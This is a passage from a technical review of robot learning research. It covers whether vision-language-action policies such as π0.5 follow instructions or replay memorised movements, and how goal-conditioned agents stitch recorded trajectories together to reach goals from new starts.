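If an instruction retrieves a remembered task, that task should be detectable inside the network. In π0.5, a vision-language part turns the image and the instruction into an internal state, and an action part uses that state to produce a movement. Chen, Hou and colleagues examined 45 trials in which the robot had switched to another trained task. Keeping each trial's image fixed, they compared the state produced by the changed instruction with the states produced by the ten trained instructions. In 34 of the 45 trials, the closest match was the task the robot carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

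They then tested whether changing the state would change the behaviour:

1. The robot received the scene and instruction of one LIBERO-Object task.
2. At every decision, the researchers replaced its internal state with one computed from another task's first image and instruction.
3. The other task's target object was also present in the scene, so the arm could move towards it.

The experiment covered 50 pairs of tasks, with four trials per pair. The arm ended nearer the substituted task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the 200 control trials. The intervention redirected the arm in all four trials for 25 pairs and in none for 21. The same kind of intervention redirected GR00T-N1.7 in 121 of 200 trials.

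However, neither model completed the substituted task, and both stopped completing the original one. The replacement state came from a single old image, so the action part no longer had an up-to-date view of the table. The experiment shows that the internal state influences where the arm goes, but not that it contains a complete program for the task. Because the experiment changed the image and the instruction together, it also can't show which of them redirected the arm.

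A further test used recorded images from a real robot to separate the effects of the instruction and the image. Replacing only the instruction's part of the state changed the target of the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 cases, while replacing only the image's part changed it in about a fifth. No robot arm carried out the predicted movements.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded activity in π0.5's action part during one task and wrote it into the same part of the model during another. The robot's movements then resembled the recorded task more than the requested one 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, they also moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, and the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials.

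This is weaker evidence of memorised coordinates than it may seem. The overwritten layers were among the last of the 18 layers in the action part, so the live scene had little chance to affect the output. Without the intervention, the arm went to the object's new position, which agrees with the finding that such policies can track a moved object.

### One instruction, several scenes

If the trouble is that each instruction came with one movement, the obvious remedy is to pair it with scenes that need different movements. Chen, Hou and colleagues call their version *Equivariant Counterfactual Training* (ECT). Its basic unit is a pair of demonstrations,

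(o, l, a) and (o′, l, a′),

with the same instruction, different scenes and different correct movements. The lookup policy can't fit both, because l alone doesn't determine whether a or a′ is right.

For LIBERO, they made the second demonstration from the first:

1. They mirrored the positions of the objects, and in some tasks also shifted them.
2. They transformed the path of the gripper in the same way.
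3. They replayed the new path in the simulator and kept it only if it completed the task.

They also changed how training uses the pairs. Ordinary training draws demonstrations independently, so the two halves of a pair rarely occur together. The *ECT loss* puts both into the same update:

L_ECT = E[ L(o, l, a) + L(o′, l, a′) ],

where L is the usual imitation loss. The table gives π0.5's success with swapped objects, averaged over three training runs. The language model's weights stayed fixed in all three versions, and the number of steps and the batch size were the same.

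| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 36% |
| With mirrored demonstrations | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% | 56% |
| With mirrored demonstrations and the ECT loss | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% | 59% |

The new data account for most of the gain. The mirrored layouts all differed clearly from the swapped ones, with objects at least 6.4 cm away on average, so the new data didn't simply reproduce the test.

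Success on changed tasks rose less, from 21% to 28%. When the instruction named a new destination in LIBERO-Spatial, the released π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 3 for the ECT version. When the instruction named a new object, both usually picked up the familiar bowl. The training data may explain the difference. It included the same destination word in different places, but every LIBERO-Spatial instruction mentioned the same black bowl, so the robot had never needed to use the word "bowl" to choose an object, and ECT didn't change that.

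### When the mirrored scene looks the same

Pairs of this kind can also make a policy much worse. In an early experiment on LIBERO-Object, Chen, Hou and colleagues mirrored each scene from front to back, and success on the unchanged tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

The mirrored scenes required different movements, but their main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the camera image, so the policy received the same instruction with nearly indistinguishable images. At best, it could learn both movements and guess which one was right.

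Success stayed at 93% when mirroring from left to right moved the landmarks to clearly different parts of the image. Adding a shift to the front-to-back mirror raised success to 97%. A useful pair therefore has to give the agent enough information in the image but not in the instruction alone.

Even the usable pairs didn't fix the swap problem in these small experiments. Success with swapped objects was 1.0% with left-to-right mirroring and 1.6% with the shifted version. The large gains came only from training one model on all four LIBERO groups, so visible differences between scenes seem to be necessary but not enough.

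### The same budget on a real arm

Demonstrations can be made more varied without adding more of them. Chen, Hou and colleagues trained a real robot arm to put one of four objects in a box, using 400 demonstrations in each version. The standard version had 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout. The ECT versions had 25 per object in that layout and 25 per object in each of three mirrored copies of it.

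| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts and the ECT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Objects and box in new positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

For the swap test, the researchers retrained the ECT versions without the layout that matched the swapped one. The gain from using four layouts is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 30 and 35 successes could be. The four layouts also covered more of the table, so some of the new positions may have been easier because they lay between trained ones.

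A dataset may already contain suitable pairs. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, a robot moves blocks and operates drawers, switches and sliding doors. These fixtures have different positions in the three training scenes, so the same instruction requires different movements. Training π0.5 on the original demonstrations with the ECT loss raised the share of trials in which it completed five tasks in a row in a fourth scene from 58% to 76%. Each version was trained only once.

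### Learning from wrong instructions

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction. For example, the images and movement from a demonstration of putting a bottle on a rack become an example of failure when paired with "put the bowl on the stove".

Their method trains two classifiers. One, D_rel, learns to distinguish matching instructions and movements from mismatched ones. The other, D_adv, learns to distinguish the demonstrator's movements from the policy's own. Together they provide a reward,

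r = (1 − w) · log D_adv + w · log D_rel,

where w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The policy then learns from recorded data by giving more weight to movements with a high estimated advantage. Some mismatches are ambiguous, because reaching for a bottle is a correct start to several tasks. The method therefore leaves out the most similar instructions when it creates negative examples. When it replaces both the instruction and the movement, it treats the result as unlabelled.

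The table compares this method with ECT on π0.5 when training updates the whole model. The scores are averages over the four LIBERO groups.

| Study | Training | Moved objects | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Hou and colleagues | Released π0.5 | 27% | 26% |
| Chen, Hou and colleagues | ECT | 44% | 34% |
| Kondoh and colleagues | Behavioural cloning | 27% | 25% |
| Kondoh and colleagues | Rewards, without mismatched pairs | 38% | 31% |
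| Kondoh and colleagues | CounterAlign | 41% | 41% |

Most of CounterAlign's improvement on moved objects came from learning with rewards. The mismatched pairs added only about 3 points there, which could be chance, but about 10 on changed tasks. This is probably because the policy learns from them which words fit a movement, but doesn't see a familiar instruction in a scene that needs a different movement. ECT does vary the scene in this way, and its gains were larger on moved objects than on changed tasks.

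On a real robot, CounterAlign also raised the average score over four household tasks from 48% to 63%, with ten trials per task. Kondoh and colleagues needed no new demonstrations, but training required at least five high-end processors, whereas ordinary training fits on one.

On CALVIN, the method raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row only from 68% to 70%. Kondoh and colleagues attribute the small gain to CALVIN's more varied data. Their ordinary π0.5 baseline also scored about ten points higher than the one in the ECT experiment, so ECT's 18-point gain may partly reflect a weak baseline.

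### Making the policy use positions

Singh and Kanjilal varied the layout much more widely, generating over 130,000 simulated demonstrations, almost all with the objects and furniture in new places. Their policy, RageVLA, also receives a list of the objects and their positions, which a separate vision module extracts from the camera image. Its success rate averaged 59% with swapped objects and 52% on changed tasks, despite having less than a tenth of π0.5's parameters. When the target moved by 28 cm along the axis where π0.5 fell to 11%, RageVLA succeeded 87% of the time.

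They also tested whether the policy uses the listed positions. In the original LIBERO-Object layouts, they gave each listed object another object's position and left the camera images unchanged. A policy that replayed a remembered movement would still have succeeded, but RageVLA's success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which is strong evidence that the listed positions guide its movements.

The experiments don't separate the benefit of the varied layouts from that of the list. The list also relies on a module that was trained with exact positions from the simulator and recognises only LIBERO's objects, so a real robot would need another source of positions and another way to recognise objects. Supplying positions explicitly may not be essential, since *Video Prediction Policy 2* reports an average of 42% with swapped objects, about twice π0.5's score on the leaderboard.

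Language models that write robot programs can do even better. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes a coding agent that beat the strongest competing method by 41.5 to 77 points, depending on the LIBERO group, averaged over moved objects and changed tasks. But *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) points out that the agent wrote a separate program for each task and each kind of change, after debugging it on 15 examples of the changed scenes, so only the exact layouts were new in the test. The π0.5 policies had no such practice, and the comparison doesn't show how well the agent's programs would work under a change they weren't written for.

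## Can an agent reach a familiar goal from a start never paired with it?

An agent that learned by copying recorded trajectories usually can't reach a familiar goal from a new start, even if the recordings cover every part of the route. To go from the study to the bedroom for the first time, the delivery robot has to *stitch* together parts of separate trips. Temporal-difference learning can do this in simple settings, and newer training methods give agents that learn by copying much of the same ability.

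Researchers also use "stitching" for a learner's ability to choose a rare short route over a common long one, or to improve on the behaviour in its data over several rounds. Ghugare and colleagues distinguish these from the ability to reach a familiar goal from a start never paired with it.

### Two trajectories that cross

Ghugare and colleagues illustrate the problem with a world of five states and two actions, "up" and "right". One data collector always goes up, from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. Another always goes right, from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. Each collects half of the data. An agent that reaches state 4 or 5 stays there.

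An agent in state 2 can reach state 4 by going up to 3 and then right. The recordings contain both moves. But hindsight relabelling takes its goals from later in the same trajectory, so training contains only these pairs of different states:

| State | Goals that accompany it in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5 |

State 2 never occurs with goal 4. A million more trajectories from the same two collectors wouldn't help, because they would repeat the same two routes.

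The general argument compares two distributions of state-goal pairs. Let h stand for the collector and β_h for its policy. In training, the algorithm picks a trajectory, which follows a single β_h throughout, and takes both s and g from it. For the test, Ghugare and colleagues use the pairs that the average policy would produce:

β(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) · β_h(a | s),

where p(h | s) is the probability that a visit to s came from collector h. This policy in effect picks a new collector at every step.

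Overall, the average policy visits each state exactly as often as the collectors do. It is tempting to conclude that the state-goal pairs match as well, but they don't. From state 2, the average policy goes up to state 3 and then turns right half the time. Its discounted probability of being at 4 later is

(1 − γ) · (γ²/2 + γ³/2 + γ⁴/2 + …) = γ²/2,

or about 0.49 when γ = 0.99. In the recorded trajectories, this probability is 0.

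The formula for an ideal cloned policy has the same gap, because p(g | s, a), the probability that goal g follows action a in state s, is 0 for every action when the state is 2 and the goal is 4. The formula therefore doesn't favour any action, so the agent's behaviour depends on how its network happens to generalise.

### Reaching the goal by ignoring it

Some cloned policies succeed on new start-goal pairs, but not always because they follow the requested goal. Ghugare and colleagues trained a *Decision Transformer* (DT), a network that predicts the next action from the goal and the recent states and actions, in a very similar five-state world. Three of ten copies with different random seeds reached the goal from the new start.

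The three successful copies had learned to go up from that start, whatever the goal. The other seven had learned to go right whenever that goal was requested, whatever the state. Both rules fit the recordings perfectly, but going up happened to be the correct first move.

The researchers then varied the collectors' behaviour at the starting states so that the right first move depended on the goal, and all ten copies failed. In a larger world with seven states, the same change reduced the number of successful copies from ten to zero.

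A successful trip from a new start is therefore not enough to establish subgoal control.

### What the maze benchmarks measured

Earlier work had reported excellent results for cloned policies on the D4RL mazes, which were designed partly to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs used in testing were already in the training data. The training trajectories started in one region and went to one of several goal regions, and the test starts and goals came from similar regions. An agent could therefore do well without combining trajectories.

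The agent's location was also a helpful cue, because in parts of the mazes the recorded direction of travel depended mostly on it. In the top row of the smallest maze, for example, the recorded agent always moved right, so the policy could choose the correct action there without using the goal.

Ghugare and colleagues recorded new data in the same mazes, using a rolling ball and a simulated four-legged robot called an "ant". Each collector travelled between random places within its own region, which overlapped only slightly with the others. The recordings of the top row now included movement in both directions. The tests used two to six start–goal pairs per maze and required the agent to travel between regions.

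Both cloning methods, DT and RvS, struggled. RvS uses a simpler network without a memory of past states. Increasing DT's data tenfold, to 10 million steps, barely improved its average success in the ball mazes, and adding layers to the network made no difference. These results match the five-state example, where more recordings of the same kind never supply the missing pair.

### Passing value back through a shared state

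Temporal-difference learning can solve the five-state example because it updates one step at a time. Suppose the goal is state 4, reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9.

1. The trajectory from 1 to 4 contains a move right from state 3 that reaches the goal. The estimate Q(3, right, 4) becomes 1. The estimate for going up from 3 stays at 0.
2. The trajectory from 2 to 5 contains a move up from state 2 to state 3. This move earns nothing itself, but state 3 now has a high value. The update gives Q(2, up, 4) = 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 0.9.

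The agent now has a reason to go up from 2 and then right from 3, although no trajectory took that route. The second update requires the algorithm to consider goal 4 in state 2, so it matters that training includes random goals from the whole dataset as well as later states of the same trajectory.

*Monte Carlo* learning instead sets each value to the reward that followed in the recording. The trajectory from state 2 ended at 5, so it received no reward for goal 4, and the estimate for going up would be 0. This difference led to the common belief that stitching needs temporal-difference learning.

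### Trajectories that don't quite meet

The five-state explanation depends on the two trajectories sharing state 3. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) points out that most realistic trajectories never share an exact state. It compares them to the path of a fly in a room, which hardly ever crosses itself, whereas the path of an ant on a sheet of paper often does. When two trajectories share no state, value can pass between them only if the network assigns similar values to similar states.

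In *exact stitching*, training contains a route from the start to some waypoint and another from that same waypoint to the goal. In *generalised stitching*, training contains a route from the start and a route to the goal, but no single waypoint connects them.

Tests also differ in the states that the agent passes through. In a *closed* test, every solution can stay within states that occurred in training. In an *open* test, efficient solutions are likely to leave those states. A failure in an open test is ambiguous, because the agent may be unable to stitch or may just be unable to handle an unfamiliar state.

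Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target squares. The grid has no walls, so the agent can't get stuck. A goal is a desired arrangement of the boxes. The table describes their two main tests.

| Test | Training task | Test task | Type of stitching | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters | Move all boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter | Move all boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter | Exact | Open |
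| Few-to-Many | Move some boxes while the others start on targets | Move all boxes | Generalised | Closed |

The temporal-difference method was DQN, which learns Q-values from a reward for a completed arrangement. The main Monte Carlo methods were contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) and C-learning, which both learn to tell whether a state actually came later in a trajectory. Each agent gathered 500 million steps of its own experience, and each result combines five training runs.

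In the Quarters test with one box, DQN succeeded almost every time on both the training task and the diagonal task. CRL and C-learning did much worse on the diagonal task than in training. With more boxes, only DQN still had any real success on the diagonal task, but its success rate also fell, reaching 0% with four boxes.

The failed attempts suggest that the agent failed because it reached arrangements of boxes that had never occurred in training. An agent can solve the task by moving every box to an adjacent quarter and then moving them all to the target quarter. Instead, the agent sometimes created unfamiliar arrangements by taking one box straight to the target quarter while others were still at the start or in between. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of boxes, so with more boxes the agent has more chances to reach one it hasn't seen.

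Temporal-difference learning can therefore find the right combination of familiar routes and still fail if the agent strays from them. The 0% result doesn't distinguish errors in combining the routes from errors made after leaving them, but inspection of the attempts showed more errors after leaving the routes as the number of boxes grew.

### Monte Carlo methods in the closed test

The Few-to-Many results were very different. CRL still did well at moving four boxes after training that required moving only three. In another version, agents trained with one of three boxes already in place, then had to move all three. Nearly all the methods, including two Monte Carlo methods, did almost as well in the test as in training. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which performed poorly overall, probably because it explored badly.

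Even here, the agents did worse as more boxes started in place during training, and DQN with temporal-difference learning did best in the harder versions. But a method with no explicit mechanism for passing value between trajectories could handle some new start–goal pairs.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the networks stitch implicitly, through the way they represent states. A simpler explanation for success on this task may be that the agent learned the rule "take any misplaced box to an empty target", which works for both two and three boxes. Such an agent could pass the test without connecting particular trajectories, much as an agent can reach a distant position by following the rule "move towards the goal". No equally simple rule would lead an agent in the Quarters test to gather all the boxes in an adjacent quarter first.

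### Why did size help in one study but not in the other?

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also enlarged the *critic*, the network that estimates values, from two layers of 256 units to two blocks of four 1,024-unit layers each. The larger critics narrowed the gap between training and test success for both temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods, and considerably raised test success for some methods.

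This seems to contradict the finding by Ghugare and colleagues that extra layers don't help. But the experiments differ in several ways:

- *What the network learns.* DT copies recorded actions, and its training pairs each state only with goals from the same trajectory. The critics estimate values, and their training also uses states from other trajectories as goals or as examples of what didn't follow.
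- *Where the data come from.* DT learned from fixed recordings that kept to separate regions of a maze. The box-moving agents practised for themselves across the whole board, so they could cover far more of the relevant situations.
- *What the test requires.* DT had to travel between regions along a route that no trajectory covered. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested larger critics only on Few-to-Many, where the agent could stay in familiar states and a simple rule might be enough.

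The results on scale show that larger critics can generalise better to new start-goal pairs in a closed test after extensive practice. They don't show that a larger network would make DQN succeed in the four-box Quarters test, or make cloning fixed recordings work.

CRL's results elsewhere support this narrower reading. In point mazes where the agent learns offline from short trajectories, CRL's success rate averages only 4%. A later version of the box-moving study, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, also describes the effect of scale more cautiously, saying that temporal-difference methods stitch slightly better but that their lead shrinks as the networks grow.

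### Adding the missing pairs to training

If a cloned policy fails because a pair is missing, an algorithm can try to generate that pair. Ghugare and colleagues call their method *temporal data augmentation*. Before training, it sorts all recorded states into groups of nearby states. It then changes about half of the training examples as follows:

1. It draws an ordinary example, with state s, action a and a later state g as the goal.
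2. It picks a random state w from the same group as g. This waypoint may belong to another trajectory.
3. It picks a new goal g̃ from the states that came after w in that trajectory.
4. It trains the policy to take action a in state s when the goal is g̃.

In the five-state world, it might start with state 2, the action "up" and goal 3. State 3 also occurs in the other trajectory, where state 4 comes next. The new example supplies the missing pairing of start and goal by teaching the agent to go up from state 2 when the goal is 4.

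The method improved RvS in five of the six mazes with ordinary state inputs, and it raised success by a factor of up to 2.5 across the experiments. It also worked with images in most cases, even though it judged which states were close only by comparing pixels. In one image task, the agent had to collect two keys after training on recordings in which each collector picked up only one.

The algorithm's weak point is its assumption that an action leading to g also leads to the nearby state w. Two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together even though the route between them is long. If the algorithm groups them together, it may teach the agent that an action leads to places the agent can't easily reach. Grouping states only by their position in the maze, rather than by all their features, improved the results further. This suggests that the results depend heavily on how closeness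 is measured.

Each augmented example also switches trajectories only once, so this procedure doesn't directly generate the pairs needed for a route with three switches. Ghugare and colleagues prove that allowing more switches never shrinks the set of goals that can be paired with a state and action, and may enlarge it.

*NEEDLEWORK* (2026) applies a related idea to robot recordings. It proposes actions that could connect two recorded situations, and a learned verifier predicts whether and when each action would lead to the target situation. It adds these connections to the training data before the robot is used, so the finished policy doesn't have to search for them.

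### A harder set of mazes

Later studies mostly use the stitching tasks in OGBench, where the training trajectories are short and the tests require much longer trips. According to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), a training trajectory covers at most four blocks of a maze, while a test in the largest maze can require the agent to travel up to 30 blocks.

The agent in these mazes is a point, an ant or a simulated humanoid. The ant and the humanoid also have to coordinate their limbs, so they may fail by falling over or getting stuck even if they have chosen the right route. The point mazes therefore isolate the stitching problem better.

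Most tests combine a new start–goal pair with a greater distance than in training, so they don't completely isolate the effect of the new pairing. A method that can make one connection may still fail if it has to make seven.

### Representing goals by what leads to them

Another approach keeps the same training pairs but changes how the network represents states. Suppose the robot represents the bedroom in almost the same way as the stretch of corridor outside it. When asked to go from the study to the bedroom, the robot will then act much as if it had been asked to go to the corridor. It has practised the trip from the study to the corridor many times, and the trip from there to the bedroom is also familiar.

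Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, train the network to produce representations of this kind. An encoder φ turns each state into a vector, and a predictor ψ uses the current vector and action to predict the vector of a later state:

ψ(φ(s_t), a_t) ≈ φ(s_{t+k}).

The number of steps k is random. Small values are the most common, but large ones also occur, so the network has to learn which states tend to follow each other over long stretches. Another predictor works backwards from the later state to the earlier one. The policy trains on these predictions and on the recorded actions at the same time. The method is called BYOL-γ, and γ controls how far ahead the predictions tend to go.

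Each prediction still concerns a single trajectory, but all the predictions use the same encoder, so two trajectories that pass through similar states can become linked. A competing method trains the network to give different representations to states from different trajectories. This can push apart the representations of a start and a goal, even when parts of different trajectories could be joined into a route between them.

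The table compares BYOL-γ with plain behavioural cloning.

| Stitching task | Cloning | With BYOL-γ |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 45% | 58% |
| Ant, large maze | 3% | 19% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29% | 51% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6% | 13% |
| Ant, medium maze, from images | 67% | 68% |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 24% | 26% |

Across eight tasks, seven of them designed for stitching, average success rose from 26% to 35%. A version that predicted only the next state averaged 26%, so the gain came from predicting further ahead. The reported results use the best weight for the extra training objective on each task, which may slightly overstate the method's performance.

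The improvement almost disappears when the agent learns from images, and no method in the comparison reached the distant goals in the giant maze. The representations make a new pair of start and goal look more familiar to the agent, but they don't provide an example of the right action for that pair.

### Telling the policy to aim for a high chance of success

A cloned policy may know several actions for a state without knowing which of them makes the requested goal likely. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, give the policy this probability as an additional input. Their method, GCReinSL, works as follows:

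1. A separate network estimates Q, the probability of reaching the goal after each recorded action.
2. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state, the goal and this Q.
3. At the same time, the model learns to predict the highest Q that any recorded action offers for a given state and goal.
4. In use, the model first predicts this highest value and then chooses the action that goes with it.

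*Expectile regression* penalizes the model much more for estimates that are too low than for estimates that are too high, so the model learns the highest value instead of an average. The estimate stays within the range found in the data.

Lei and colleagues explain the benefit with an example much like the five-state world. From state 2, going up reaches state 4 with probability 1/2, and going right reaches it with probability 0. A policy given 1/2 as its target will therefore go up.

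The 1/2 is the probability under the average policy, which can switch collectors at state 3. In the recordings, however, no trajectory that goes up from 2 reaches 4. The network that estimates Q learns from goals within the same trajectory, so it can produce the 1/2 only by generalising. The example shows how a good estimate would help, but not how the method obtains one.

In practice, the estimates seem good enough to help. GCReinSL improved both DT and RvS on all the ball and ant mazes recorded by Ghugare and colleagues, and it generally did better than temporal data augmentation. In the medium ball maze, augmentation often produced paths that cut across walls, while GCReinSL found a path similar to the one from IQL, a standard temporal-difference method.

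On six older D4RL ant mazes, a version of GCReinSL given a target return instead of a goal location scored a total of 316.4 out of 600, compared with 126.3 for DT and 432.0 for IQL. Most start–goal pairs in the D4RL mazes also occur in training, so these totals are weaker evidence of stitching than the results on the newer recordings.

### Imagining where an action could lead

Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues return to the idea of adding goals, but use a learned model to generate them. Their method, TD-Aug, trains a model M that takes a state and an action and outputs a random state the agent might later reach. The model should satisfy

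M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) · P(· | s, a) + γ · E[ M(· | s′, a′) ],

where P gives the next state, s′, and a′ is an action that the average policy might take there. With probability 1 − γ, the model outputs the next state itself. Otherwise, it outputs a state that could follow from the next one.

This is temporal-difference learning applied to future states instead of rewards. In the five-state world, the model for going up from state 2 can use what it has learned about state 3, including the move right to state 4, so it can propose state 4 as a goal for that action. The policy then trains on the missing pair. Because the model applies the same rule at every step, it can connect any number of trajectories.

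When γ is close to 1, nearly all of the training signal comes from the model's own predictions, so errors can build up. TD-Aug reduces this problem by also training the model on states that occurred later in the same trajectory. At the discount used for navigation, γ = 0.998, ordinary temporal-difference learning would give recorded states a weight of only 0.2%, while TD-Aug gives them about 20%.

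Half of the policy's training goals come from the model and half from the recordings. The table compares three versions of the same cloned policy. The "same-trajectory model" generates new goals but never connects trajectories.

| Stitching task | Cloning alone | With same-trajectory model | With TD-Aug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium maze | 55% | 70% | 99% |
| Point, large maze | 26% | 28% | 97% |
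| Point, giant maze | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Point, maze with teleporters | 44% | 48% | 66% |
| Ant, medium maze, from images | 45% | 60% | 84% |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 12% | 19% | 28% |

In the four point mazes, average success rose from 31% to 79%. The same-trajectory model reached only 37%, so most of the gain came from the new pairings rather than from additional goals. Temporal data augmentation with groups of nearby states reached 50%. The best competing method, which learns distances between states, averaged 58% and matched TD-Aug in the giant maze, but it almost always failed in the maze with teleporters.

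With image inputs, TD-Aug raised the average from 29% to 56%. The gain is smaller against a stronger baseline, another cloned policy with a different network, which scored 45%. CRL also averaged 56%, and HIQL, which learns values and chooses its own intermediate goals, reached 69%.

The manipulation tasks involve moving two or three cubes and solving a puzzle with buttons. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues created recordings that each contained one basic action, such as moving a cube or pressing a button. The tests required several such actions in a row. Cloning succeeded 13% of the time after training on these short recordings, and TD-Aug raised the success rate to 52%. Cloning scored 44% when trained on longer recordings that contained several actions each. Imagined goals made up for the lack of long demonstrations, at least in these simulated tasks.

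The same goals can help other learning methods. When the researchers used them to train CRL's value estimates, its average success in the point mazes rose from 4% to 36%. Goals from the same-trajectory model didn't help. CRL's poor results therefore came largely from the pairs it was trained on. This supports the explanation for why larger critics did well in the box-moving task but cloning on a fixed set of recordings didn't improve with size.

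TD-Aug's model relies on temporal-difference learning, while its policy still learns by copying actions, so the method doesn't show that stitching is possible without temporal-difference learning. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues prove that with a perfect model and only imagined goals, their method is equivalent to one round of improvement over the average policy. It can find a route that no collector took, but one round won't necessarily find the best route. Each result averages only three training runs, and the method hasn't been tested on real robots.

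### A subgoal where the routes meet

A planner can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the right intermediate goal. If an operator sends the robot from the study to the corridor and then from the corridor to the bedroom, both requests are familiar. In the five-state world, requesting state 3 before state 4 has the same effect.

This may be one reason HIQL does well on the ant and humanoid tasks. It uses learned values to select a subgoal, which a low-level policy then tries to reach. *MSPR* (2026) reports that HIQL succeeded 93% of the time with the ant in the medium maze and 89% with the humanoid. BYOL-γ, which chooses actions directly, scored 58% and 51% on these tasks.

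*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a planner that generates subgoals without passing values back in this way. The planner did better than policies without subgoals on most stitching tasks, but HIQL still did better than the planner on some of the ant and humanoid mazes, probably because its value estimates carry information about the goal from one trajectory to another. A planner also has to identify which waypoint connects the two routes, so using subgoals moves part of the stitching problem from the policy to the planner.

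Good subgoals could also keep an agent among familiar states. In the four-box Quarters test, a planner could have the agent move all the boxes to an adjacent quarter before moving any of them further. Each request would be an ordinary training task, which could make the agent less likely to scatter the boxes across three quarters. Bortkiewicz and colleagues didn't test such a planner, so it's unclear how much of DQN's failure it would prevent.

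## Does control hold for distant subgoals and for long sequences of them?

Control usually weakens as subgoals get farther away, and an agent that can reach each subgoal separately may still fail to reach them in sequence. Subgoals can pair a start and a goal that were not paired in training. A planner may choose a subgoal farther away than any goal in training, or a nearby one that the agent never practised reaching from the state it is in after the previous subgoal.

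Small failure rates add up over a sequence. Suppose the delivery robot reaches each subgoal 95% of the time. If that rate stays constant and the attempts are independent, the robot completes ten subgoals in a row with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each handover also lowers the next success rate by one percentage point, from 95% for the first subgoal to 86% for the tenth, the robot would complete all ten only 37% of the time. To complete all ten 90% of the time, it would need a constant success rate of about 99% per subgoal.

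### From short trips to long ones

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies whether an agent trained on nearby goals can reach distant ones. Let d(s, g) be the distance from a start s to a goal g, measured by how hard g is to reach from s. A policy has *horizon generalisation* if being optimal for every start and goal with d(s, g) < c, for some distance c, makes it optimal for all starts and goals.

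They connect this to a second property, *planning invariance*. A policy has it if

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = Plan(s, g).

Here w is a waypoint that a planner chooses on the way to g. A planning-invariant policy acts the same whether someone requests the distant goal or the waypoint, so it gains nothing from having a planner. With a planner that finds shortest routes, the argument from one property to the other goes as follows:

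1. The policy is optimal for all trips shorter than c.
2. Take a goal g less than 2c away. The planner picks a waypoint w halfway along the shortest route, less than c away.
3. The policy's action for w is optimal. Since w lies on the shortest route to g, the same action is also optimal for g.
4. By planning invariance, the policy takes this action when the request is g. It is therefore optimal for all trips shorter than 2c, and the same argument extends this to 4c, 8c and so on.

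The first step of the argument requires that the policy can already reach nearby goals reliably from anywhere, so the argument covers new distances but not new places. A policy that moves at random is perfectly planning-invariant because its actions don't depend on the goal, but it doesn't meet this requirement.

### The triangle inequality

One way to obtain such a policy is to train a network to estimate distances and then choose the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal. But after training on short trips, an ordinary network could output almost any number for a long one. Myers and colleagues therefore favour *quasimetric* networks, whose structure guarantees that

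d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for any three states. This is the triangle inequality. Unlike an ordinary distance, a quasimetric can differ between the two directions, which is useful if a robot drives down a ramp more easily than up it.

Suppose the network estimates that the middle of the corridor is 4 units from the kitchen and that the nursery is 5 units from the middle. Its estimate of the distance from the kitchen to the nursery then can't exceed 9 units, even if no training trip joined the two rooms. This is another way to achieve stitching. But the triangle inequality sets only an upper limit, so the estimate could still be too low.

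Myers and colleagues measure η, the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a quasimetric method called CMD and about 0.5 for versions of CRL that used straight-line distances between learned representations. After three doublings, an agent with η = 0.8 would keep 51% of its original success rate, and one with η = 0.5 would keep 12.5%.

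They also trained a simulated ant and a simulated humanoid to reach goals up to 10 metres away. The table gives η for three doublings of the distance.

| Distances compared | Ant in a maze, CMD | Ant in a maze, CRL | Humanoid, CMD | Humanoid, CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m and 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 m and 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25 m and 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

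In the maze, the quasimetric agent did almost as well at 30 metres, three times its longest training distance, as at 15. But its success rate fell by three quarters between 25 and 50 metres. The proof assumes that every step works perfectly, while a real network adds some error each time the distance doubles. The humanoid gained much less from the quasimetric network, so the structure of the distance estimate probably wasn't its main limitation.

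### Why not train on distant goals?

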